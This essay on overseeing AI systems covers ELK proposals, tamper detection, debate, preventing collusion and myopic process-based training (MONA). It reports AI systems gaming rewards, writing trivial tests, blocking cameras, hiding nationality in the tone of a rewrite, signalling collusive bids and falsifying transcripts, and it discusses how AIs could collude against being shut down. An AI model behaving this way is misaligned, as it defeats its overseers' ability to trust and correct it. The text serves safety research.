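The theorem does not rule out methods that examine how a system produces its answers. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ideas and received 197 proposals, according to its *ELK prize results*. It awarded $274,000, but for each main family of proposals it also described a case in which the method could fail.

One proposal was to penalise a reporter whose answers change abruptly when the world has changed only slightly. Suppose a thief repeatedly puts up a screen showing a picture of the diamond, a little faster each time. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames of the video, so nobody can see it happen. The direct translator gives the same answers for the ninth and tenth attempts, because the thief did almost the same thing both times, while the human simulator suddenly changes its answer. However, it is hard to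 measure how much the world has changed. If the predictor represented the world as a list of sentences, inserting the word "not" would barely change the list but might completely change the situation it describes.

Another idea was to reward the reporter when its answers help a second AI system with some task. This could encourage it to give real information. But it could also teach the two systems to communicate in a private code, with the reporter hiding information in its choice of words while telling people whatever they expect to hear.

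The Alignment Research Center was looking for a method that works even in the worst case, so it counted even one plausible failure against a proposal. A method that fails in an unlikely case could still be useful in practice, but it would take experiments to find out how useful.

Measurement tampering means changing what is recorded without changing the thing being measured. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built datasets to test how well detection techniques tell real successes from tampered measurements. Simple techniques did better than the baselines but left considerable room for improvement. Roger and colleagues noted that nobody had yet built datasets that closely matched the structure and difficulty of real tampering.

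*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes a related approach that starts from the normal reason a diamond appears on camera, which is that the diamond is in the vault. In a new case, people would ask whether the predictor is forecasting a diamond on camera for that same reason. They wouldn't have to train the system to answer questions, but they would still need examples where they knew nothing was wrong. A clever new way of protecting the diamond might also look abnormal, so overseers would have to investigate alarms about honest plans as well as fakes.

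By 2025 researchers were also training language models to explain the internal activity of other models. But in June 2026 Friedl and colleagues still listed practical ways to use a system's internals to train it to be honest as future work, along with new benchmarks and tests on models with hidden knowledge. The failed probe in Wen and colleagues' experiment is a reason to be cautious about relying on internals. The agents in OpenAI's July evaluation showed that tampering has become a practical problem.

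### Auditors whom the factory cannot choose

Audits of human institutions have a similar problem, and researchers have tested a remedy on a large scale. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent a report to the regulator. A factory could choose an auditor known for lenient reports. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit, but doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported. The regulator could revoke the licence of an auditor who lied, but this threat hadn't kept reports honest.

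The trial covered 473 factories. About half, chosen at random, came under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund, set at 45,000 rupees in the first year, whatever the report said.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

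Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors reported that 73% of factories were just below the limit, where a report would attract little attention, compared with 19% in the repeat measurements. Across all pollutants, they wrongly reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules reduced these false reports by about 80%.

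Some firms audited factories under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution where the new rules applied. This is strong evidence that the rules changed the auditors' behaviour and didn't just attract more honest auditors.

Average pollution from the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the worst polluters cleaned up their water. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues explain this by how the regulator used its powers. It threatened to close a factory or cut off its utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit, so a factory slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report.

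Because the researchers introduced most of the rules together, the trial doesn't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues don't think higher pay alone would have achieved much, since auditors could have kept the money and gone on inventing readings. They also warn that the benefits might fade over time if the engineers who repeat the measurements start colluding with the auditors.

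### What carries over to AI auditors

An AI auditor doesn't depend on a client for income, but a developer can still create the same pressure to be lenient. If a team tries several AI auditors and keeps the one that passes most of its work, it selects for leniency, much as the factories did. The same happens if the team's approval is part of the auditor's reward. As with the factories, the remedy is for someone outside the team to choose the auditor and decide how to score it.

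Random rechecks should also work here. In the earlier example of the builder and the auditor, staying silent about a concealed failure was worth 0.5 points on average. If the overseer reliably rechecked 20% of the auditor's reports, the chance of exposure would rise from 10% to 28%, and staying silent would be worth −0.4 points on average.

The fixed fee matters less for an AI auditor, which has no bills to pay, but the auditor still needs enough computing time and access to do the work. If it can't read the whole record, it has to guess, like the agents in Cahyono's experiment whose logs were too long to send.

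The trial is less informative about auditors' ability. Gujarat's auditors knew how to measure pollution but reported false numbers because it paid, so better incentives could fix the problem. Better incentives wouldn't help an AI auditor find problems that both it and the builder are unable to recognize.

A second measurement of a factory's waste water is much better evidence than a second opinion from a similar AI model. If the checking model makes a mistake, it will penalise an auditor that got the answer right. Over time, the auditor would learn to predict what the checker will conclude, just as the human simulator predicts what a human will conclude.

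The engineers in Gujarat could also repeat any reading, so auditors couldn't tell which ones were safe to falsify. But if an overseer can recheck short programs and not designs for a new data centre, an AI auditor could learn to be accurate about the programs and lenient about the designs, even if the overseer chooses which programs to recheck at random.

A developer could test random assignment, rechecks and accuracy bonuses separately by training many copies of an AI auditor under different rules. Duflo and colleagues couldn't do this because their sample was too small.

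### Paying one AI system to refute another

An overseer could reward a second AI system for finding what is wrong with a report instead of rechecking it herself. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two systems to argue in front of a human judge, who decides which one wins. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss, so if one wins with probability w, the other wins with probability 1 − w.

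Suppose the saver's adviser claims that her account is worth a million dollars. She can't check a year of trades, but an opponent could point to one holding that makes up half the total and say nobody has ever paid the listed price for it. The adviser must then produce a buyer or lose the argument, and the saver has to judge only that point. Irving and colleagues' case depends on the claim that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, each debater does best to tell the truth as convincingly as it can.

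A judge could learn something far beyond her own ability by watching a game. Someone who knows only the rules of chess can't tell whether White can force a win from a complicated position, but if two perfect players play it out, she only has to see who wins. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) notes that any two-player zero-sum game can serve as a debate about which player wins.

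Irving and colleagues drew a similar analogy between debate and PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe that the class includes many problems whose answers nobody could check quickly without help. The analogy assumes that both debaters play perfectly. The original paper's experiments included debates about pictures of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, a much simpler subject than a company's accounts.

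*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) later relaxed the assumption of perfect play. The debater arguing for the correct answer can work out, with limited computing time, a strategy that wins with at least a certain probability, such as 0.9, whatever its opponent does. The result applies only to questions for which a suitable debate exists, and it assumes that the judge follows the debate's rules correctly.

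A dishonest debater can still make an argument too long to refute. If an argument has 100 independent steps and each looks 99% likely to be right, the chance that they are all right is only about 37%. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is false without knowing which step is wrong. According to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), such "obfuscated arguments" let a dishonest debater force a draw under the classic rules.

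*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes different rules. One system, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true. The estimator can therefore express doubt without finding the exact mistake. The protocol counts as a success if the prover answers almost all questions correctly whenever neither system can do better by changing its strategy.

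"Almost all" may not be enough if a few questions matter much more than the rest. A protocol that is right 99.99% of the time would still get 100 questions in a million wrong, and one of those might be whether it is safe to give a system more power. The guarantee also describes where training should end up, but training may not get there. Irving and colleagues mention that unstable training could cause honest debaters to lose the ability to rebut lies, and a dishonest debater could then beat them.

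### When both debaters gain from a lie

Two debaters that care only about winning can't both gain by working together, because their chances of winning always add up to 1. Taking turns to win doesn't help either, since each would still win half the time. To collude, they need a shared benefit from outside the debate. A developer could create one by accident, for instance by also scoring both systems on whether the customer is happy. Or both systems might have goals that people would interfere with if they knew the truth.

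Let g be what each debater gains, measured in wins, if the judge keeps a false belief. If the debaters are evenly matched and neither exposes the false belief, each expects 0.5 + g. If one exposes it and the judge is certain to recognise the truth, that debater gets 1. Staying silent is therefore better only if g is worth more than half a win.

A less reliable judge makes collusion easier. If she believes a true exposure only 80% of the time, and otherwise keeps the false belief and gives the win to the other side, exposing the lie is worth 0.8 + 0.2g. Silence is then better if g is above 0.375. If she does no better than a coin toss, any shared benefit makes silence better. Graders in one of Wen and colleagues' experiments did worse than a coin toss after training, although they heard only one side.

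Debaters can also mislead the judge without gaining anything. If both are copies of a model with a false belief, neither will challenge that belief. And if a lie persuades the judge more often than its refutation does, training will favour lying on both sides, even though the debaters remain opponents. Debate gives an opponent a reason to improve what the judge can see, but she still judges by appearances, and the improvement helps only if she responds to it.

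### Many systems that differ

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that people can readily prevent collusion even among AI systems much more capable than they are. Drexler, who is best known for early work on nanotechnology, republished the argument with new comments in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. He proposes dividing large tasks in the way organisations do. Some systems would compete to suggest plans, others would criticise them, people would choose among them with advice from further systems, and specialised agents would carry out each step while others monitored the work. He doesn't assume that any of these systems is trustworthy. Instead, he lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder:

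| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|
| few systems are involved | many systems are involved |
| it works even if some refuse to join | one refusal ruins it |
| the systems have similar histories and goals | their histories and goals differ or conflict |
| any system can communicate with any other | information flows only through a few channels |
| they interact repeatedly and see what others did | each makes a single decision and sees little |
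| all of them know that these conditions hold | they lack this shared knowledge |

Developers can choose most of the conditions in the second column, and Drexler thinks they often have practical reasons to. For example, different systems suggest a wider range of plans, and varied critics find more mistakes.

As with the copied auditors, extra systems protect people only if they differ from one another. Suppose each of 50 critics has a 5% chance of exposing a false report. If they all act independently, the chance that at least one exposes it is about 92%. If they are ten copies each of five independent models, and copies always behave alike, the chance is about 23%.

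OpenAI's ExploitGym agents met most of the conditions that make collusion easier, including a shared model and message board, and having many agents offered little protection. This fits Drexler's account, but it also shows that his conditions for preventing collusion can be hard to maintain, since OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately. Cahyono ended mutual approvals by wiping agents' memories, which gives some support for limiting what systems remember.

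Critics of Drexler's approach argue that twenty systems far cleverer than people will probably find a way to cooperate if they would all do better by it. They might not need to communicate, because each could predict how the others would reason and cooperate only with those it expected to do the same. People couldn't join such an arrangement, because they couldn't predict the systems well enough.

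Giving the systems different goals might not stop them from colluding. Two systems that want to use the world's resources in completely different ways might still both prefer a coin toss for control of everything to letting people switch them both off. Only systems with exactly opposite goals would have nothing to gain from such a deal. Developers can give two debaters exactly opposite scores but, as Turner's objection implies, a system's goals may not match its score.

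This reply assumes systems that pursue long-term goals and know a lot about one another. Drexler's design tries to avoid both by using fixed models that answer one question at a time with only the information they need. He claims that some arrangements prevent collusion, so one that fails doesn't refute him. But critics can still object that developers may not use such arrangements. Developers may prefer a single large model if it outperforms a group of narrower ones, and companies already sell agents that work for long periods, keep notes and cooperate with other agents. Some people who accept Drexler's case for large, carefully restricted groups still expect two unrestricted debaters to collude once they are capable enough.

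The argument is therefore more convincing about systems developers could build than about those they are building now. It also applies best to systems that give advice, because people can ignore a bad answer. They lose that option if they let the same systems run factories and weapons.

### What people would still have to do

Someone has to find out the truth in at least some cases without relying on the system under test. For the vault, that might mean opening the door and having a jeweller examine the stone. People would need to do this for complicated plans as well as simple ones, because a reporter that is honest about simple plans may not be honest about complicated ones. They would also need to keep some of these cases out of training to test the reporter with.

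Gujarat's regulator had to pay for reliable audits and then act on them. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per factory, including the factories' spending on cleanup, and produced benefits of about $7,300. Before the trial, the regulator mostly ignored the audit reports because it thought they were inaccurate. An overseer who gets thousands of AI audits a day might also ignore most of them, even if they were good.

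In a debate, the judge must decide the last small point correctly, even when the answer is unwelcome or the losing side is more persuasive. She must also choose what the systems debate, since a perfect answer about the saver's balance won't reveal a problem that nobody asked about. Under Drexler's plan, people have to keep the systems separate even when connecting them would be faster. They must also take a lone critic seriously without stopping work at every objection.

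In an AXRP interview with Filan, Christiano compared the future he expects if alignment fails to being a very rich person whose instructions somehow never lead to anything. This person doesn't know whom to talk to and can't find out what is happening on the ground or whom to hold accountable. They could easily afford more cameras, auditors and rival advisers, but would still need a way to tell which to believe.

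## Would judging how the work was done remove the incentive?

Unlike adding cameras and auditors, process-based evaluation leaves results out of the score. If the saver scores each of her adviser's trades in advance, a false gain that later appears on her display doesn't raise the adviser's score. The adviser could still propose altering the display, but the proposal would score well only if the saver judged it a sensible way to manage a pension.

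Stuhlmüller and Byun made this case in their 2022 essay for Ought and credited the idea mainly to Christiano and Jonathan Uesato, a researcher at DeepMind. Stuhlmüller and Byun expect systems trained on outcomes to eventually compromise sensors or corrupt institutions if that is an easier way to raise their scores.

To score steps, someone must first divide a long task into short ones that each make sense on their own. Researchers call this factored cognition. Stuhlmüller and Byun give the example of finding out whether to take iron supplements. An assistant could clarify the question, search for studies, and check whether each study's subjects resemble the person asking, whether it was a randomised trial and how likely it is to be biased. It would then discard the weak studies and summarise the rest. A person can demonstrate or score any of these steps without knowing whether iron will help.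 But the answer can only be as good as the procedure, and Stuhlmüller and Byun call this one "far from a great process".

### Early experiments in mathematics

The first experiments used process scoring mainly to make models more accurate. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two approaches on school arithmetic problems. They trained one model using only whether its final answers were right, and another to imitate full solutions written by people. Each model attempted each problem 96 times, and the researchers took either the most common answer or one chosen using a separate model trained to predict whether an attempt would reach the right answer. People checked the reasoning behind a sample of the correct answers.

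| Training | Choice among attempts | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Final answers only | most common | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Written solutions | most common | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | second model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Written solutions | second model | 14.8% | 4.4% |

The two approaches produced similar numbers of right answers, but the model trained on final answers more often reached them by faulty reasoning. One problem asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly worked out six masks a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and answered 12. Because 12 is the right answer, a score based only on the answer would reward the faulty step too. The exact rates of faulty reasoning are uncertain, because the people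 checking often disagreed about what counted as a mistake.

The second model learned only from final answers, yet its predictions matched people's judgements of the steps (85%) better than they matched the labels it was trained on (77%). Recognising a sound step was probably easier for it than working out the answer. When Uesato and colleagues used this model's scores as the reward, faulty reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other work a bad step can improve the result, as when manipulating customers raises their reported satisfaction. The safety argument is about such cases, so arithmetic is a poor test of it.

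*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found a clearer gain in accuracy. People labelled about 800,000 steps in solutions to harder mathematics problems. The researchers trained a model on the labels to estimate the probability that each step was correct, then multiplied these probabilities to score the whole solution. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, choosing the best-scoring of 100 attempts gave the right answer 72.9% of the time. Using a scorer trained on final answers gave 63.8%, and taking the most common answer gave 61.3%.

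Lightman and colleagues attribute the gain to more precise feedback, since a wrong final answer doesn't show where the reasoning failed. They describe it as a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better, but say it is unknown whether this holds outside mathematics. The experiment also couldn't test whether a system would learn to fool the scorer, because the model writing the solutions was never trained on the scorer's ratings. And the people labelling the steps had the correct final answer, which an overseer doesn't have when judging work that only the AI system can do.

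### Training one step at a time

Scoring each step isn't enough to remove the incentive to mislead, because ordinary reinforcement learning also credits a step with the rewards that come after it. If rᵢ is the reward for step i and T is the last step, training favours the action at step i that leads to the highest expected total:

rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T

An early step can therefore pay off by making later steps easier to score well on, even if it earns little itself. MONA, the method that Farquhar and colleagues tested, cuts this connection. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and the method works as follows:

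1. The system takes one action.
2. The overseer estimates how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, without observing what it leads to. This estimate is the approval, aᵢ.
3. Training adjusts that action using only rᵢ + aᵢ.
4. The system takes its next action, and no later score counts towards the earlier one.

The score accounts for later consequences only as far as the overseer foresees them. A system trained this way can still learn a long plan, but only if she thought each step was worth taking.

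In one of the experiments, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem. The program's score depended on how many of the tests it passed. A good set of tests counted about a tenth as much as a program that passed them all.

Suppose thorough tests earn 0.1 and the program then passes 60% of them, for a total of 0.7. Trivial tests also earn 0.1, but the program passes them all, for a total of 1.1. Ordinary training therefore favours the trivial tests. Under MONA, the test-writing step earns 0.1 either way, so training doesn't favour the trivial tests.

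Models trained in the ordinary way learned to write trivial tests and programs that exploited them. They scored well in training but badly on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back. Models trained with MONA scored lower in training but better on the held-back tests, although both groups received the same feedback. The MONA models also tried the trick, but training didn't reinforce it. This is good evidence that the method works as intended in a simple case. However, the task had only two steps, and the researchers had told the model it was a bad programmer so that it would have room to improve.

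MONA makes a system indifferent to later rewards, but it doesn't penalise scheming. A system that misleads people out of habit, or to pursue a goal it acquired elsewhere, could therefore keep misleading them.

### What the method costs

The only success the MONA models lost in the programming test was false, because the measure was flawed. When the measure is accurate, giving up later rewards reduces real performance. Farquhar and colleagues think AlphaGo's Move 37 would have been difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA.

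Judging how the work was done doesn't limit a system to human ability. Suppose the approval for each action equals how well a human expert would do after taking over from that point. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a system that always picks the action with the highest combined score will then do at least as well as the expert. It improves on the expert one decision at a time, whereas a system that imitates the expert only matches them. But the proof assumes that the approval is accurate.

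An experiment in a simulated grid world shows what happens when approval is less accurate. The system earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the task when it detects a box going in. If the system first blocks the camera with one box, it can get both boxes into the hole and score twice. With accurate approval, a system trained one step at a time did the task properly, while systems trained to look far enough ahead learned to block the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the system had to look further ahead to do the task at all. An overseer with poor judgement may therefore have to allow some planning for later rewards, which brings back part of the risk.

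In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on then-current systems, because those systems could do only limited harm and developers could still catch and correct their cheating. They proposed it for much more capable systems, and for special cases where a developer can't tolerate even rare hidden failures. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face weakens their advice against using it sooner, since OpenAI uncovered the attack only several days after it began.

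### Schemes that pay off later

The same method should remove the reward for joint schemes in which one system gives something up now and another makes up for it later. Suppose an overseer scores an auditor's report as soon as she reads it, giving 0.8 points for evidence of a fault and 0.5 for a clean report. If the auditor keeps quiet about a fault, the builder will return the favour on the next task, which earns the auditor another point. Training that adds up both tasks favours silence, by 1.5 to 0.8. If training counts only one step at a time, the later point is left out and reporting the fault scores higher, by 0.8 to 0.5.

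Judging how the work was done should also help with the weakened sensors in Christiano's 2021 story. A machine that designs a sensor with a flaw for others to exploit would gain nothing from the good reports that follow. It would be rewarded for the flaw only if the flawed design looked better to whoever approved it.

The experimental evidence on this is inconclusive. Farquhar and colleagues had two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, where each could outbid the other in exactly half. The researchers expected ordinary training to produce collusion, with the agents taking turns to win at a very low price, and MONA to produce honest competition. During training the agents did try to collude. Some told each other the most they could pay, and others hid this information in an opening bid of 0.0001 or 0.01. But the agents ended up competing under both methods, which the researchers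 attribute mainly to the difficulty of training two agents at once, so the test couldn't show whether MONA prevents collusion.

Some joint schemes don't depend on later rewards. Copies of a model that overlook the same fault, for instance, would still approve one another's work. If an overseer gives a whole team one score for a joint report as a single step, all its members gain immediately from making the report look good. The method also might not have stopped the OpenAI agents that gave up their own chances for the group, since their individual scores already gave them no reason to do so.

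The benefit also disappears if the approval depends on results. Farquhar and colleagues showed this in a test where a model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. They rigged the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. In one version, a second, fixed model made the decision from the rewritten text, and the score for that decision served as the approval. The first model learned to convey the nationality through the tone of its rewrite, and the fixed model inferred it. Together, the two models got around the requirement to remove nationality without any agreement between them, even though training optimized only one step ahead.

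An overseer could make this mistake without noticing. If she asked a prediction market how useful an action would be, traders might spot the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high score. She would then approve the action without knowing why it would work.

### Judging a step is also difficult

Process-based evaluation needs a judge who understands the steps. An outcome-based method can improve a computer chip's layout by measuring its area and power use, but someone judging the process would need to know a great deal about chip design. Uesato and colleagues conclude that process-based methods can compete with outcome-based ones in general only if people get better at understanding such work, perhaps with help from AI systems that debate it.

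Smaller steps are easier to judge, and a developer using MONA has to keep each one too small to do unacceptable harm by itself. Farquhar and colleagues say this could be a strong constraint on very capable systems, and nobody knows how small the steps would need to be. Even a short step can contain a complete deception. In the programming test, for example, a model could cheat within its second step by writing a program that listed the expected answers.

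A system can also win approval by persuasion. Farquhar and colleagues show that MONA removes the incentive to influence later rewards, but not the incentive to influence the approval itself. Wen and colleagues' graders, who accepted more wrong answers after the system was trained, were judging single answers, so one-step training wouldn't have protected them. Asking the system to explain each action may help an overseer understand it, but also gives the system more opportunity to persuade her. However, developers can collect approvals before training and spend weeks investigating a single step, while Wen's graders had only three minutes.

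Most developers who score steps use another model as the scorer, and models can learn to exploit that scorer too. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained models on competition mathematics using only such scores. The models earned nearly perfect scores while solving very few of the problems. One scorer encouraged elaborate but flawed reasoning, and the other encouraged text with so little content that there was little to get wrong. The second scorer's ratings also tended to stay high when the researchers paired a solution with an unrelated question. The model they trained was small and the problems were hard, so its low accuracy isn't surprising, but its scores should have been low as well.

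Other experiments have had similar results. In *Stop Summation*, a 2025 paper on training with step scores, a model learned to put its entire solution into one extremely long step because a formula penalised attempts with more steps. This left no separate steps to judge. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) reports a training run in which the step scores kept rising while the agent's success rate peaked and then fell.

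Not all of these failures count against process-based evaluation as Stuhlmüller and Byun meant it. Developers call any model that scores steps a "process reward model", but some of these models learn from results. One of the scorers that Tiwari and colleagues tested estimates the chance that an attempt will succeed, and the scorer for agents learned from completed attempts. Neither measures whether a step makes sense to a person. Still, a scorer trained on people's judgements would also copy them imperfectly, and a system could learn to exploit the differences.

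### Why DeepSeek scored answers instead

DeepSeek tried scoring steps while developing R1 but gave it up. The company gives three reasons in its paper *DeepSeek-R1*. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, they are hard to check, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels are too expensive at scale. Third, a model that scores steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more computing power and complicates the work. DeepSeek found step scores useful for ranking finished answers but not worth the extra computation in large-scale training.

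DeepSeek also thought that people's written solutions were not always the best examples for a model, because they often leave out the checking and reconsidering that went into them. R1-Zero sometimes mixed Chinese and English, so for R1 the company added a reward for keeping to one language. Even this mild demand for readable reasoning slightly reduced performance.

DeepSeek published few details of its attempt at scoring steps, and says the failure doesn't rule out the approach. Its reasons are strongest for mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. For tasks with no reliable check, such as writing, DeepSeek used human-written examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, because longer training against a learned scorer risked reward hacking. Process-based evaluation has most to offer on those tasks, and DeepSeek's experience doesn't show that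 scoring outcomes works better there.

Competition could still push developers towards judging systems by outcomes. Stuhlmüller and Byun hoped that process-based systems, once established, might protect themselves. If one part of a system proposed a change that improved the results but made the system harder to understand, another part would reject it. A reader of their essay objected that the people running the system would have little reason to include such a rule, since they would be under strong pressure to improve results. The reader thought process-based systems were more likely to win by being cheaper, because developers can reuse a well-defined part, such as a vision system, in many products.

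A compromise is to reward both a sensible process and a good result. Stuhlmüller and Byun would accept a small amount of outcome-based training in systems that are mostly process-based. Farquhar and colleagues warn that ordinary training on both scores favours a process that looks good and also produces a high-scoring result. An agent trained to make money might discover that it could do so by emailing ransomware. If a scanner penalised it for sending malicious code, it could learn to compress the code so that the scanner missed it. Under MONA, compressing the code would earn no extra reward, because it wouldn't make the action seem more useful to the overseer.

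### The record is one more measured outcome

An overseer who scores the process usually scores a record of it, such as written reasoning or a log of actions. In the earlier notation, she sees a record R(s) as well as the observations O(s). But two courses of events that produce the same observations and the same record still get the same score, even if the work was completely different. The record helps her only to the extent that it is hard to produce without doing the work it describes.

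This is a particular problem when the system being scored writes the record. The loan test shows that a clean record may reveal little. Another model read the rewritten applications and penalised any mention of nationality. Models trained in the ordinary way almost never triggered the penalty, but they made better decisions than anyone could have made without knowing the applicant's nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the decisions got much worse, which showed that the models were using nationality.

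One application came from a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The data favoured Welsh applicants, and the summary praised her "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed her nationality to English, the summary warned that the same finances left an "extremely low margin". A judge who read only one of the summaries would have found it a reasonable comment on a tight budget. Models trained with MONA didn't describe the same finances differently depending on nationality, and their decisions were about as good as possible without using it.

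The experiment suggests that the penalty didn't teach the models to hide what they were doing. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding mentions of nationality. The models still left it out and conveyed it through tone. The researchers think the models were already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began. The reward for good decisions then taught them to convey it indirectly.

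The loan test also had a safeguard that should make a record more reliable. The model decided on the loan without seeing the original application, so the rewritten text had to contain everything it used. Stuhlmüller and Byun recommend dividing work into separate parts like this, which makes the information passed between them visible. In the loan test, the rewritten text contained that information in a form the judge didn't recognise.

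Outside such experiments, a system may be able to change the record directly. The OpenAI agents that expected a scorer to check their transcripts tried to falsify them. An overseer can have separate software keep the log, but that software is another sensor that she has to protect, as she would a camera.

The saver is in a stronger position if she approves an action before anyone carries it out. If her bank executes only the orders she has approved, an order can't misdescribe the trade, although the trade may have effects she didn't foresee. This works for trades, payments and changes to software, where the proposal and the action can be the same thing. It works less well when the job is to find something out. An AI auditor's main product is a report on what it examined, so an overseer who scores that report is again reading a record.
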